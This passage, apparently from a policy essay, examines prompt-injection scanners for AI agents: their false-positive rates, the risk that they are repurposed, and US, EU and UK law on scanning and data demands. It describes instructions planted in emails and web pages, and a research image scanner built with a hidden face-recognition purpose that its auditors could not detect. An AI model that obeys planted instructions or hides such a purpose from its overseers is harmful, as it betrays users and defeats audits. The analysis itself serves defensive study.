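If warning the agent does a thousandth as much harm as missing an attack, a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. The scanner in the first example would then be well worth running, even though only 8% of its flags are correct. This is why Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems with efficient responses could accept false positive rates of 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks.

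If the software asked the user about each flag, about 92% of the questions would concern harmless text, and people who already approve nearly every permission request would soon learn to dismiss these too. Warning only the agent avoids that problem, but the agent may then ignore a legitimate request in a colleague's email without the user knowing why.

Reports to the police have a much higher c. Police figures on child abuse material give some idea of how often such reports are wrong or irrelevant. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, reported in 2022 that Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. The police confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and found that 471 (11%) did not concern such material. The rest can't simply be counted as false alarms, because the police may have lacked enough information to decide.

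Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them, or 48%, not relevant under German criminal law. Neither country's figures measure a scanner's error rate, because some reports begin with a user's complaint or involve a human reviewer, and material that companies must report in the United States may be legal in Germany. But the figures do show how much innocent or irrelevant material can reach the police through a reporting system.

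The *New York Times* described one such mistake in August 2022. A father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin in February 2021 because a nurse wanted a doctor to see it before a video appointment. His phone uploaded the photos to Google, and Google's software flagged them as possible abuse. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of email and family photos and provided his phone service.

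Apple's plan would have required 30 matches with known images before anyone at the company reviewed them, whereas Google's classifier could flag a new photo based on what it showed, much as an injection scanner classifies new text. Google's process included a human review, but that didn't prevent the mistake. The father's explanation depended on a medical appointment that the photos did not show.

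An injection scanner that wrongly flags a doctor's email does far less harm, because the flag doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong. This holds only if the provider keeps injection flags out of decisions about closing accounts or reporting people.

### Figures that would settle the dispute

Providers could remove most of the uncertainty about false positives by publishing more figures. The most useful would be the share of harmless items that the scanner flags in real use, with separate rates for email, web pages, files and code. Providers should measure this share at the same threshold as any attack success rate they report. Otherwise, a provider could take its security figure from a strict setting and its false positive figure from a lenient one.

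Users would also need to know what share of flags are correct and who decides whether a flag is correct. A provider could have reviewers check a random sample of flags from users who consent. Customers who hold their own logs could do the same without showing the text to the provider. To find attacks the scanner missed, reviewers would also have to check a large sample of unflagged text, because attacks are so rare.

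False positive rates for particular kinds of work would show whether the errors fall mainly on a few groups. An audit that could reveal hidden targets could also measure these rates, by running the scanner on security articles, clinical letters, legal evidence and ordinary office mail. If the true false positive rate were 0.1%, a test of 10,000 harmless items would produce about ten flags, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.15% with confidence. A million items would produce about 1,000 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% of its true value.

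Providers also need to count what happens after a flag. They could report how many injection flags led to a warning, a withheld page, a paused task, stored text, human review or action against an account, as well as how many people challenged a flag and how many challenges succeeded. Users can hardly challenge a flag they never see, so the provider would first have to tell them when the scanner has changed what their agent could read or do.

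## Do scanners come to be used for other purposes?

Companies have changed some scanners to look for new things, trigger harsher responses and report flags to more people. The documented cases involve image matching, email and antivirus software, and classifiers that look for misuse by an AI company's own users. None involves an injection scanner. But a provider could retarget an injection scanner with little effort, and outsiders might not notice.

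Critics fear that a provider will introduce a scanner to protect users from third parties and later use it to police those users or serve its own interests. Confirming that this has happened requires knowing what the scanner did at first, what it does now, and whether the new use grew out of the old one. A provider that builds a separate classifier for hacking requests is looking for more than it did before, but it hasn't repurposed its injection scanner. This distinction matters for judging how likely an injection scanner is to be repurposed, though users may see little difference because both programs read the same mail.

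### Three kinds of change

A provider can change what a scanner looks for, what happens after a flag, or who learns about it. The table illustrates each change with the vendor's email that an agent reads while drafting replies to meeting requests.

| Change | Example | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New target | The scanner also flags emails that mention a strike | Retrain the classifier or add another |
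| New consequence | A flag leads to human review or a closed account, where it used to produce a warning | Change the software and, for review, train staff |
| New recipient | The user's employer or the police learn about the flag | Set up a channel and usually change the terms of service |

These changes can happen separately. A provider could add a recipient, for example by sending injection flags to employers, while still scanning only for planted instructions. It could also scan for something new and censor what the agent reads without reporting anyone.

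The definition of "attack" can also broaden without retraining. Khodayari and colleagues found that some website owners plant instructions to stop AI systems from using their content. A scanner that strips out such a notice keeps the agent on the user's task, but it also helps the provider's agent ignore the owner's wishes.

### Why a new target costs little

Most of an injection scanner's software is not specific to injection. The parts that collect and split up what the tools return could also send the vendor's email to a classifier built to detect any other subject.

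Replacing the classifier also takes little work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard follows a written policy, so a new target requires a new policy, while a probe needs new weights. The open model behind PIShield, the probe that did well against fixed attacks, represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. A simple probe on one layer therefore has 4,097 learned numbers, one weight for each of those plus a constant. The researchers fitted theirs to 20,000 example texts, and a language model could write that many on another subject.

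Accuracy is harder to get. If the new target is rare, most flags will be wrong, as they are for injections. A provider that wants to close accounts or call the police then needs staff to check the flags, which costs money, and those staff may object or talk to journalists. But someone searching for a few individuals might accept many wrong flags.

### An image scanner with a hidden second purpose

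Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, built an image scanner that found copies of listed pictures, as such scanners should, and also recognised one person's face. Like the software in Apple's plan, it used a neural network to compute fingerprints. The network H turns an image X into a list of 256 numbers, and the scanner flags the image if

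‖H(X) − dᵢ‖ < T

for any fingerprint dᵢ on the list of illegal images. The left side is the distance between the two fingerprints, and T is the threshold.

The researchers assumed an adversary, such as a government agency, who supplies the network to messaging companies and can add a few pictures to the list. The adversary trains the network to give similar fingerprints to altered copies of the same picture and, at the same time, to different photos of the target person, while giving photos of anyone else different fingerprints.

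The list then needs an entry that matches the target's face, but an auditor would notice a portrait among abuse images. The researchers therefore altered an unrelated picture almost invisibly until its fingerprint matched the average fingerprint of the target's photos. They used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images, and one altered picture was enough for each target.

They trained ten scanners of this kind, each for a different person, and compared them with ten ordinary ones. The figures are medians.

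| Measure | Ordinary scanner | Scanner with hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the target recognised | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless images flagged, per million | 2,873 | 2,774 |

An auditor who measured accuracy or counted false flags would see no meaningful difference. Jain and colleagues say an auditor with photos of the target could detect the second purpose. But that auditor would have to know whom to look for.

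A rule like Apple's, which required 30 matches before anyone could open the flagged photos, would limit such a search. At a recognition rate of 67%, a phone would need to hold about 45 new photos of the target to produce 30 matches on average. The scanner could still find the target's own phone or a close relative's, but not the phone of a stranger who had taken one picture.

The experiment shows that a hidden purpose is feasible, but it is not evidence that anyone has deployed one. It also used pictures, so the same percentages may not hold for text. However, the adversary in the study first has to get companies to install its network, whereas a provider that builds its own injection scanner already controls the classifier.

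### From abuse images to terrorist content

Fingerprinting has spread from child abuse images to terrorist material. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images on companies' servers. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints for terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body the four companies founded in 2017, took over the database. The forum concentrated at first on groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and in 2021 it announced that it would add other material, including attackers' manifestos.

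This new target was less clearly defined. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in many countries whatever the reason, but a news organisation may lawfully show part of an extremist video, and a human rights group may keep the whole video as evidence. The forum's later additions show that a list can keep growing after it is extended to a new subject.

The companies made the change openly, though, and put terrorist videos on a new list, separate from the list of abuse images. This history supports the prediction that a successful scanning technique will attract new uses. It gives less support to the prediction that companies will secretly alter an existing scanner.

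At a July 2022 meeting about a proposed European law on scanning for child abuse material, officials from Europol, the European Union's police agency, suggested extending detection to other kinds of crime. They also wanted the police to receive the resulting data unfiltered. Balkan Insight reported on the minutes of the meeting in September 2023. The proposal remained limited to child abuse, so the minutes are evidence of pressure to widen scanning, but not that a scanner was used for other purposes.

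### Fable 5's safeguards against AI developers

The clearest case of an AI provider scanning in what may be its own interest dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Its system card described safeguards against using the model for frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models or designing chips for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

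For hacking and biology, Anthropic openly switched users to an older model, but here Fable 5 would go on answering, only less well. Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and attaching a small set of extra weights. The user would have seen only a disappointing answer, which any model sometimes gives. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

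AI researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The next day, Anthropic said it would make the safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic still targets these requests, but according to its system card as revised on 11 June, it now handles them as it does requests about hacking and biology, and tells the user or API customer when it has flagged one.

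People disagree about whether the target serves the public or the company. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also notes that its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In another section of the card, Anthropic calls the first version "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that both motives played a part. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was restricting. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that if the aim were to slow AI down, the leading company should hold itself back and give everyone else access.

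Some commentators objected mainly to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, but that hiding the refusal was a serious mistake. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* similarly describes the hacking and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, because they notify users when they act.

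Anthropic introduced these safeguards as new classifiers for misuse by customers, and nothing in its account suggests that it adapted an injection scanner. The case is still relevant to injection scanning because a provider inspected users' work for a subject that touches its business and was willing to conceal how it responded to flagged work. But Anthropic did disclose the policy in its 319-page system card, and that disclosure allowed critics to force a change. Without it, a customer would have had great difficulty proving that Anthropic had weakened an answer on purpose.

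### OpenAI's reports to the police

OpenAI's scanning for violence shows how a scanner can keep looking for much the same thing while the consequences for users and the people who receive the information change. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company sent conversations to human reviewers when it detected users who were planning to harm others. The reviewers could ban accounts, and OpenAI might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

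Two months before that post, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada. Staff reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and debated whether to call the police, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the same user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban that month.

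Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The suspect had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts helped to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She said this work had begun several months earlier, so the shooting wasn't its only cause. After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated systems'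 thresholds.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as of April. Classifiers, reasoning models, image fingerprints and lists of blocked terms flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then read the flagged text, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation, which may lead to a police report. Users can appeal against a ban. Since autumn 2025, parents whose account is linked to a teenager's may also receive a notice if the system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact who could also be notified.

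Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. We therefore cannot tell how much the looser criteria increased reporting, or how often the reports were right. OpenAI sends far more reports about child abuse. It sent 126,597 to NCMEC between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

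OpenAI cited the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. The company had told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody, then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. According to Rijo, the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved a child's life, but investigators needed both sides of the conversation to find out whether the man was planning a murder.

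This is the best-documented case of an AI company expanding what it does with scan results and who receives them. It shows that a company can loosen its rules for reporting within months, without building a new detector. It doesn't show a protective scanner being used against the people it protects, because OpenAI's scanner looked for users' breaches of the usage policy from the start, and OpenAI never presented it as protection against third parties.

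The case also shows that a provider has good reason to err towards reporting more. Ministers summoned OpenAI because it had reported too little. Seven families of people killed or injured in the attack are suing the company, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). Owen and Hayes cite the case in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, where they urge Canada to regulate chatbots under its planned online harms law. A person whom OpenAI reports by mistake may never learn where the report came from, and is unlikely to attract comparable support.

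When an agent reads messages from other people, a misuse classifier can more easily attribute their words to the user. For example, someone who receives a death threat may ask an agent to summarise it and draft a police complaint, and the classifier could flag the threat as though the user had written it. A reviewer would probably see the mistake, but only by reading the user's private correspondence.

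### The reply that widening can be open and useful

Defenders of scanning can accept all these cases and still reject the critics' conclusion. OpenAI widened its referrals publicly, partly at the request of elected ministers, to prevent killings. Fingerprinting terrorist videos helps companies remove recordings of murders that users keep uploading. A society may reasonably want both. If every such change were ruled out as function creep, companies could not act on what they learn from a disaster.

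This reply works well for changes that people can see and contest, but less well when the public hears about a change afterwards. O'Leary's letter shows that OpenAI already had a threshold for police referrals in June 2025, two months before its post described the practice to users. The reply also leaves open who should decide. The ministers who pressed OpenAI are accountable to voters, but the company still sets its own criteria and chooses what to publish about the results.

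A second reply is that spam and malware filters, which work much like injection scanners, have stayed largely within their purpose over decades of use. Email companies extended them from unwanted advertising to phishing and infected attachments, but these additions also protect the recipient. Injection scanners may well develop more like spam filters than like misuse classifiers.

There are exceptions. The New York Times reported in October 2016 that Yahoo, under a secret court order, had adapted its scanner for spam, malware and child abuse images to search incoming mail for a digital signature linked to a terrorist organisation. Users did not know that the scanner had a new target or that its results went to a new recipient. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced that the antivirus company Avast would pay $16.5 million over claims that it had collected customers' browsing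 records through its software and sold them through a subsidiary. The claims concerned data collection, not a retargeted virus detector, but users had installed the software for protection.

Of the many email and antivirus companies, only two are known to have used their scanners for other purposes. This suggests that repurposing is uncommon, though secret cases would be missed. Most spam filters put suspicious mail in a folder that the recipient can check, so people would soon complain if a filter began to hide political newsletters. An injection scanner that withholds a page usually notifies only the agent, so the user is less likely to notice if it starts to block other kinds of content.

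### Evidence that would count

The most direct evidence for the critics would be an internal document, a court record or a provider's announcement showing that an injection scanner had begun to look for something else. Cases in which an unchanged scanner's flags led to closed accounts or police reports would also support them. So far, the known cases of AI companies policing their users involve classifiers built for that purpose. This counts somewhat in the providers' favour, but injection scanners are new, and outsiders cannot inspect most of them.

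If a scanner's targets stayed the same for several years, that would be evidence against the critics, provided the company had said in advance what the scanner was for. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's hacking classifiers should block, from ransomware to attacks on power stations, and what is outside their scope, including cheating in games, collecting data from websites and ordinary financial crime. Anthropic warns that the list may change and that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities. Researchers could still use the list as a baseline. If the hacking classifiers later began to block game cheats and Anthropic had not revised the list, game cheats would be an undisclosed new target.

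Auditors of an injection scanner could repeat their test on harmless emails with each new version. Suppose an old version flagged 100 of 100,000 messages about trade unions and a new one flagged 150. If the messages were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 600 comparisons. It would need explaining, though the cause could be innocent, such as a new attack that imitates union emails. Jain and colleagues' results support the worry that such a test would miss a search for one person.

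New consequences and recipients are easier to check because they leave traces outside the classifier, such as closed accounts, police files and court cases. OpenAI has promised a report on violence and other safety issues every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not said whether it will include the number of referrals by country or of accounts banned. To test the claim about repurposing, the reports would also need to show which kind of scanner produced each referral, and whether the flagged words came from the user or from something an agent had read.

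## What governments can obtain or require

Governments can demand records that an AI company already holds, and some can make a company look for material it would otherwise ignore. American police usually need a warrant to read what a user's agent has read, but a scanner's records could help them decide whose account to open. Laws on compulsory scanning mostly concern child abuse material and were not written for AI agents. Export controls put more direct pressure on Anthropic in June 2026, when it trained a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 while the US government was restricting access to the model.

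### Warrants, subpoenas and secrecy orders

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how American authorities get data from companies that carry or store communications. Investigators can get basic account details, such as a name and address, with a subpoena. They need a court order based on specific facts to get other records, such as a log of the account's activity. For the contents of communications, they generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause.

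In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that a user's prompts and a model's answers are contents. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no person is at the other end. By the same reasoning, the vendor's email is still contents after the agent copies it to the provider.

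A scanner's flags and scores are harder to classify. The Act defines contents as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A label marking an email as containing planted instructions describes the email's substance, so police should need a warrant for it. But an account's risk score, or the date a company banned the account, looks more like an ordinary business record. A provider could insist on a warrant for all of these, though a court might disagree.

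Anthropic promises to tell users about requests for their data, with exceptions, including when a court forbids it. A user who isn't told can't contest the request, and Pfefferkorn, in the earlier *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025), asks whether OpenAI would contest such an order on the user's behalf. The promise also doesn't cover the vendor who wrote the email. American courts have generally held that senders lose their constitutional claim to privacy in a message once it reaches the recipient.

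Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant or other order. The government has separate powers in national security cases, and companies may publish only rough figures for the demands they receive under those powers. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 such demands for 2024.

### Privacy in data that a company holds

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment didn't protect bank records or dialled phone numbers, because customers had voluntarily given them to a company. Read broadly, this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, would leave almost everything an agent reads unprotected, since all of it passes through the provider's servers.

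The US Supreme Court began to narrow the doctrine for digital data in 2018, when it ruled that police generally need a warrant for a week of phone location records. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, extended that protection to two hours of location history stored by Google. The government had argued that users chose to turn the feature on. The Court answered that users also choose to send an email or add a calendar entry, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It compared location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. An AI agent that drafts replies to meeting requests reads several of these kinds of data.

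*Chatrie* concerns location data, however. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that *United States v. Warshak* is the stronger authority for chat logs. In that 2010 ruling, a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails stored by a provider. Large technology companies now commonly demand a warrant nationwide before handing over content.

The court in *Warshak* said that a company's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails might defeat their expectation of privacy. A provider that promises to scan everything its agent reads comes close to that description. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), however, another federal appeals court held that Google's users kept their expectation of privacy against the government even though Google's terms said it might review their content.

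Some courts have been less protective. One ruled that a defendant's exchanges with a public chatbot were not confidential, partly because the provider's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities, according to the National Law Review. That ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which has its own test, but prosecutors can use similar reasoning when arguing about searches. Pennsylvania's highest court found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon notes. *Chatrie*, which was decided later, makes that court's reasoning harder to defend.

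Legal protection also doesn't always keep evidence out of court. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie's own conviction will stand, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant was defective.

### Demands for chatbot records

The first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data became public in October 2025. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators didn't know the administrator's name, so in the warrant they identified the account by that prompt and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI gave investigators a spreadsheet of data.

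This case is a good argument for access. The investigators already had evidence against a particular person, a judge approved the search, and only one account was likely to match. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) lists other investigations in which police have sought or used chatbot conversations, including arson, fraud and vandalism cases. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to block a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. He had said the records would reveal his defence strategy, and the judge left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

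The Sherlock Holmes warrant also worries civil liberties lawyers because the government used it to find out whose text it had. A "reverse" warrant of this kind could also be used to identify every user who had written about a subject. Google's experience suggests that such requests multiply once a company complies. Warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google then changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

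EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would be less willing to use AI to learn, express themselves or seek help. A warrant requirement answers this worry when police search one suspect's account, because an innocent person's conversations stay private unless a judge finds good reason to open them. This doesn't hold for a reverse search, which has to go through other people's data to find the suspect.

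Reported demands are still few but growing fast. The table combines figures from three OpenAI disclosures and one from Anthropic. Non-content data means account details and similar records.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
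| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both of the content requests it received, which covered eight accounts.

These numbers are far smaller than the number of reports that the companies send after their own scans and reviews. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent about 160 child abuse reports to NCMEC for every government request it received. For people worried about what an AI company tells the authorities, the company's own detection systems therefore matter at least as much as the demands it receives.

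### The orders in the New York Times case

Courts can also order disclosure in civil cases, which the table omits. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers joined the litigation. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally have deleted. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered temporary chats and output to API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

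District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). The court later scaled it back, but the publishers could still seek the data OpenAI had already preserved.

Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. OpenAI had sampled them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the conversations and produce only those that involved the publishers. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Wang had found the logs relevant and thought that removing identifying details, along with other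 safeguards, protected users well enough, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.

In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) notes that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

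In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding tools that could search its output, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A Ukrainian article, Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports that the publishers claim OpenAI had already assembled 78 million anonymised conversations to measure possible infringement, and later ran a filter that detected and logged repeated text. If the publishers are right, OpenAI's internal checks had produced the kind of evidence they were looking for.

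The case shows that a court can override a promise to delete data after 30 days. Not storing the data is safer. OpenAI said in June 2025 that the preservation order did not affect API customers with zero retention.

### What a scanner adds to ordinary logs

If a provider already stores the whole conversation, police with a warrant can get the vendor's email whether or not a scanner flagged it. The scanner mainly adds an index. If its flags are stored, a simple query can list the accounts where a particular kind of text was flagged, without a search through an enormous collection of conversations.

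Police investigating a prompt injection hidden in white text could ask a provider which agents had read it, and then warn the victims. But if the provider retargeted the scanner to recognise a protest group's newsletter, the same query would produce a list of the group's readers.

American law doesn't settle whether police could obtain such a list. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a warrant for data on everyone near a crime scene was an unconstitutional general warrant. The Supreme Court didn't decide in *Chatrie* whether such warrants are valid, and in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal decision on reverse warrants for chatbots. Two justices wrote in *Chatrie* that police had first sought further data on all 19 phones found near the robbery, and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Until the law is clearer, users depend on a provider's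 willingness to object to such requests.

A flag could also help police get a warrant for an individual account. The judge must find a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If only 8% of a scanner's flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a scanner with a low error rate, a flag alone is poor evidence. But the judge may not know that figure unless the provider has measured and published it. A flag for prompt injection should count for even less, because it suggests that someone else attacked the user.

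Enforcement records can label very large numbers of people as rule-breakers. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June. Users appealed about 398,000 of the bans, and the company reversed about 42,000, or roughly one in ten of those appealed. These bans don't come from injection scanning, and many may concern spam or fake accounts, but each leaves a record that someone broke the rules.

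Pfefferkorn sums up the risk that governments will seek retained data as "if you keep it, they will come". If a provider stores no conversations, a retained flag may be the only record of what an agent read.

### When a company's scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a company searches a customer's files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, police can usually look at the same material without a warrant, but they need a warrant to search further than the company did.

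In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email to a known image of child abuse. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was acting as a government body or a government agent, and that the analyst had searched further than AOL had.

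In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched all four images attached to an email, but no one at Google had looked at them before a police officer opened them. Another appeals court held that the officer needed a warrant. Two other appeals courts have sided with the police in similar cases, reasoning that a fingerprint match makes a file's contents virtually certain.

A classifier that judges new text offers no such certainty, so even the reasoning that favours the police would be hard to apply to an email that only a classifier had flagged. If a reviewer at the provider reads the email and reports it, police can probably read the same passage without a warrant, but they probably need one if only software has read it. This gives customers a legal reason, besides privacy, to prefer a scanner whose flags no employee reads.

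The outcome also depends on whether the company chose to scan. According to Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, courts would probably treat a company that scans under a government mandate as the government's agent, whereas the Fourth Amendment would not apply to truly voluntary scanning. A mandate would therefore mean searching everyone's phone or mail without suspicion, which is hard to reconcile with the amendment.

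Lawfare describes a possible way around this problem. The Supreme Court has allowed police to use drug-sniffing dogs without a warrant because the dogs reveal only illegal drugs. A scan that reveals only illegal images might be lawful for the same reason. This argument wouldn't help a government that required AI providers to classify text, because possessing an email with planted instructions isn't a crime and any such classifier would also flag innocent messages.

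American lawmakers have a practical reason to leave scanning voluntary, because a mandate could make the evidence unusable in court. Federal law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material they become aware of, but explicitly doesn't require them to search for it.

### Europe's dispute over compulsory scanning

European law protects the confidentiality of communications more directly. The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies to intercept or monitor messages without users' consent, with limited exceptions. In December 2020 its rules began to cover webmail and messaging apps, so companies that scanned them for child abuse images risked breaking the law. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and EU-linked reports to NCMEC fell by more than half within months.

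Child safety groups regard that fall as evidence of the harm a ban on scanning would do. The fall shows that most of these reports depended on scanning, but not how many of the missing reports would have led police to a child in danger. Police figures from Ireland and Germany suggest that many reports are of little use to police.

In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed companies to scan voluntarily for child abuse material and grooming. In 2024 it extended the exemption until 3 April 2026. Without an exemption, the ordinary confidentiality rules apply in full to messaging and webmail services.

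A permanent law has been much harder to agree on. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which a court or independent authority could order a service to detect grooming and both known and new images of child sexual abuse, even in encrypted messages. Lawyers for the Council, which represents the member states' governments, warned in 2023 that such orders would amount to surveillance of everyone using the service. That November, the European Parliament asked to limit the orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages.

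The governments did not agree on their own position until November 2025. Their version dropped compulsory detection, made the voluntary exemption permanent, and asked the Commission to consider later whether compulsion was necessary. Parliament and the governments have to agree on one text before it can become law.

The proposal covers messaging services and companies that host users' content. An AI provider that stores customers' files might count as a host. But an agent that fetches the vendor's email isn't the email service, so authorities who wanted to search mail would more naturally send a detection order to the email company.

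### What EU privacy law allows a provider to do

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to much of what a provider does with personal data in Europe. It recognises network and information security as a legitimate reason to process such data, which supports scanning for planted instructions. However, a company that collected data for security generally can't reuse it for an incompatible purpose without consent or a law that permits this. A provider that wanted to search the same emails for signs of crime would therefore have to justify the new use separately.

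The GDPR also lets senders find out what a company holds about them, which American law mostly does not. The vendor could ask for a copy of any personal data the provider had stored from the email. But the vendor would have to know which provider to ask, and the provider might be unable to connect a flag stored without a name to the vendor.

Governments can restrict these rights by law to fight crime or protect national security, but EU courts limit how far they can go. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A law requiring AI providers to search everything agents read for evidence of crime would face a strong challenge on that basis.

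The EU's AI Act adds only limited protection. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that it doesn't adequately deal with agents that carry personal data between a person's private and working life. Most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may not fall into that category. The EU has also postponed those obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

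### Britain's scanning power

Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already allows compulsory scanning. The regulator, Ofcom, can order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. It can do the same for terrorist content, but only where users have shared it publicly. If no suitable technology exists, Ofcom can order the company to try to develop some.

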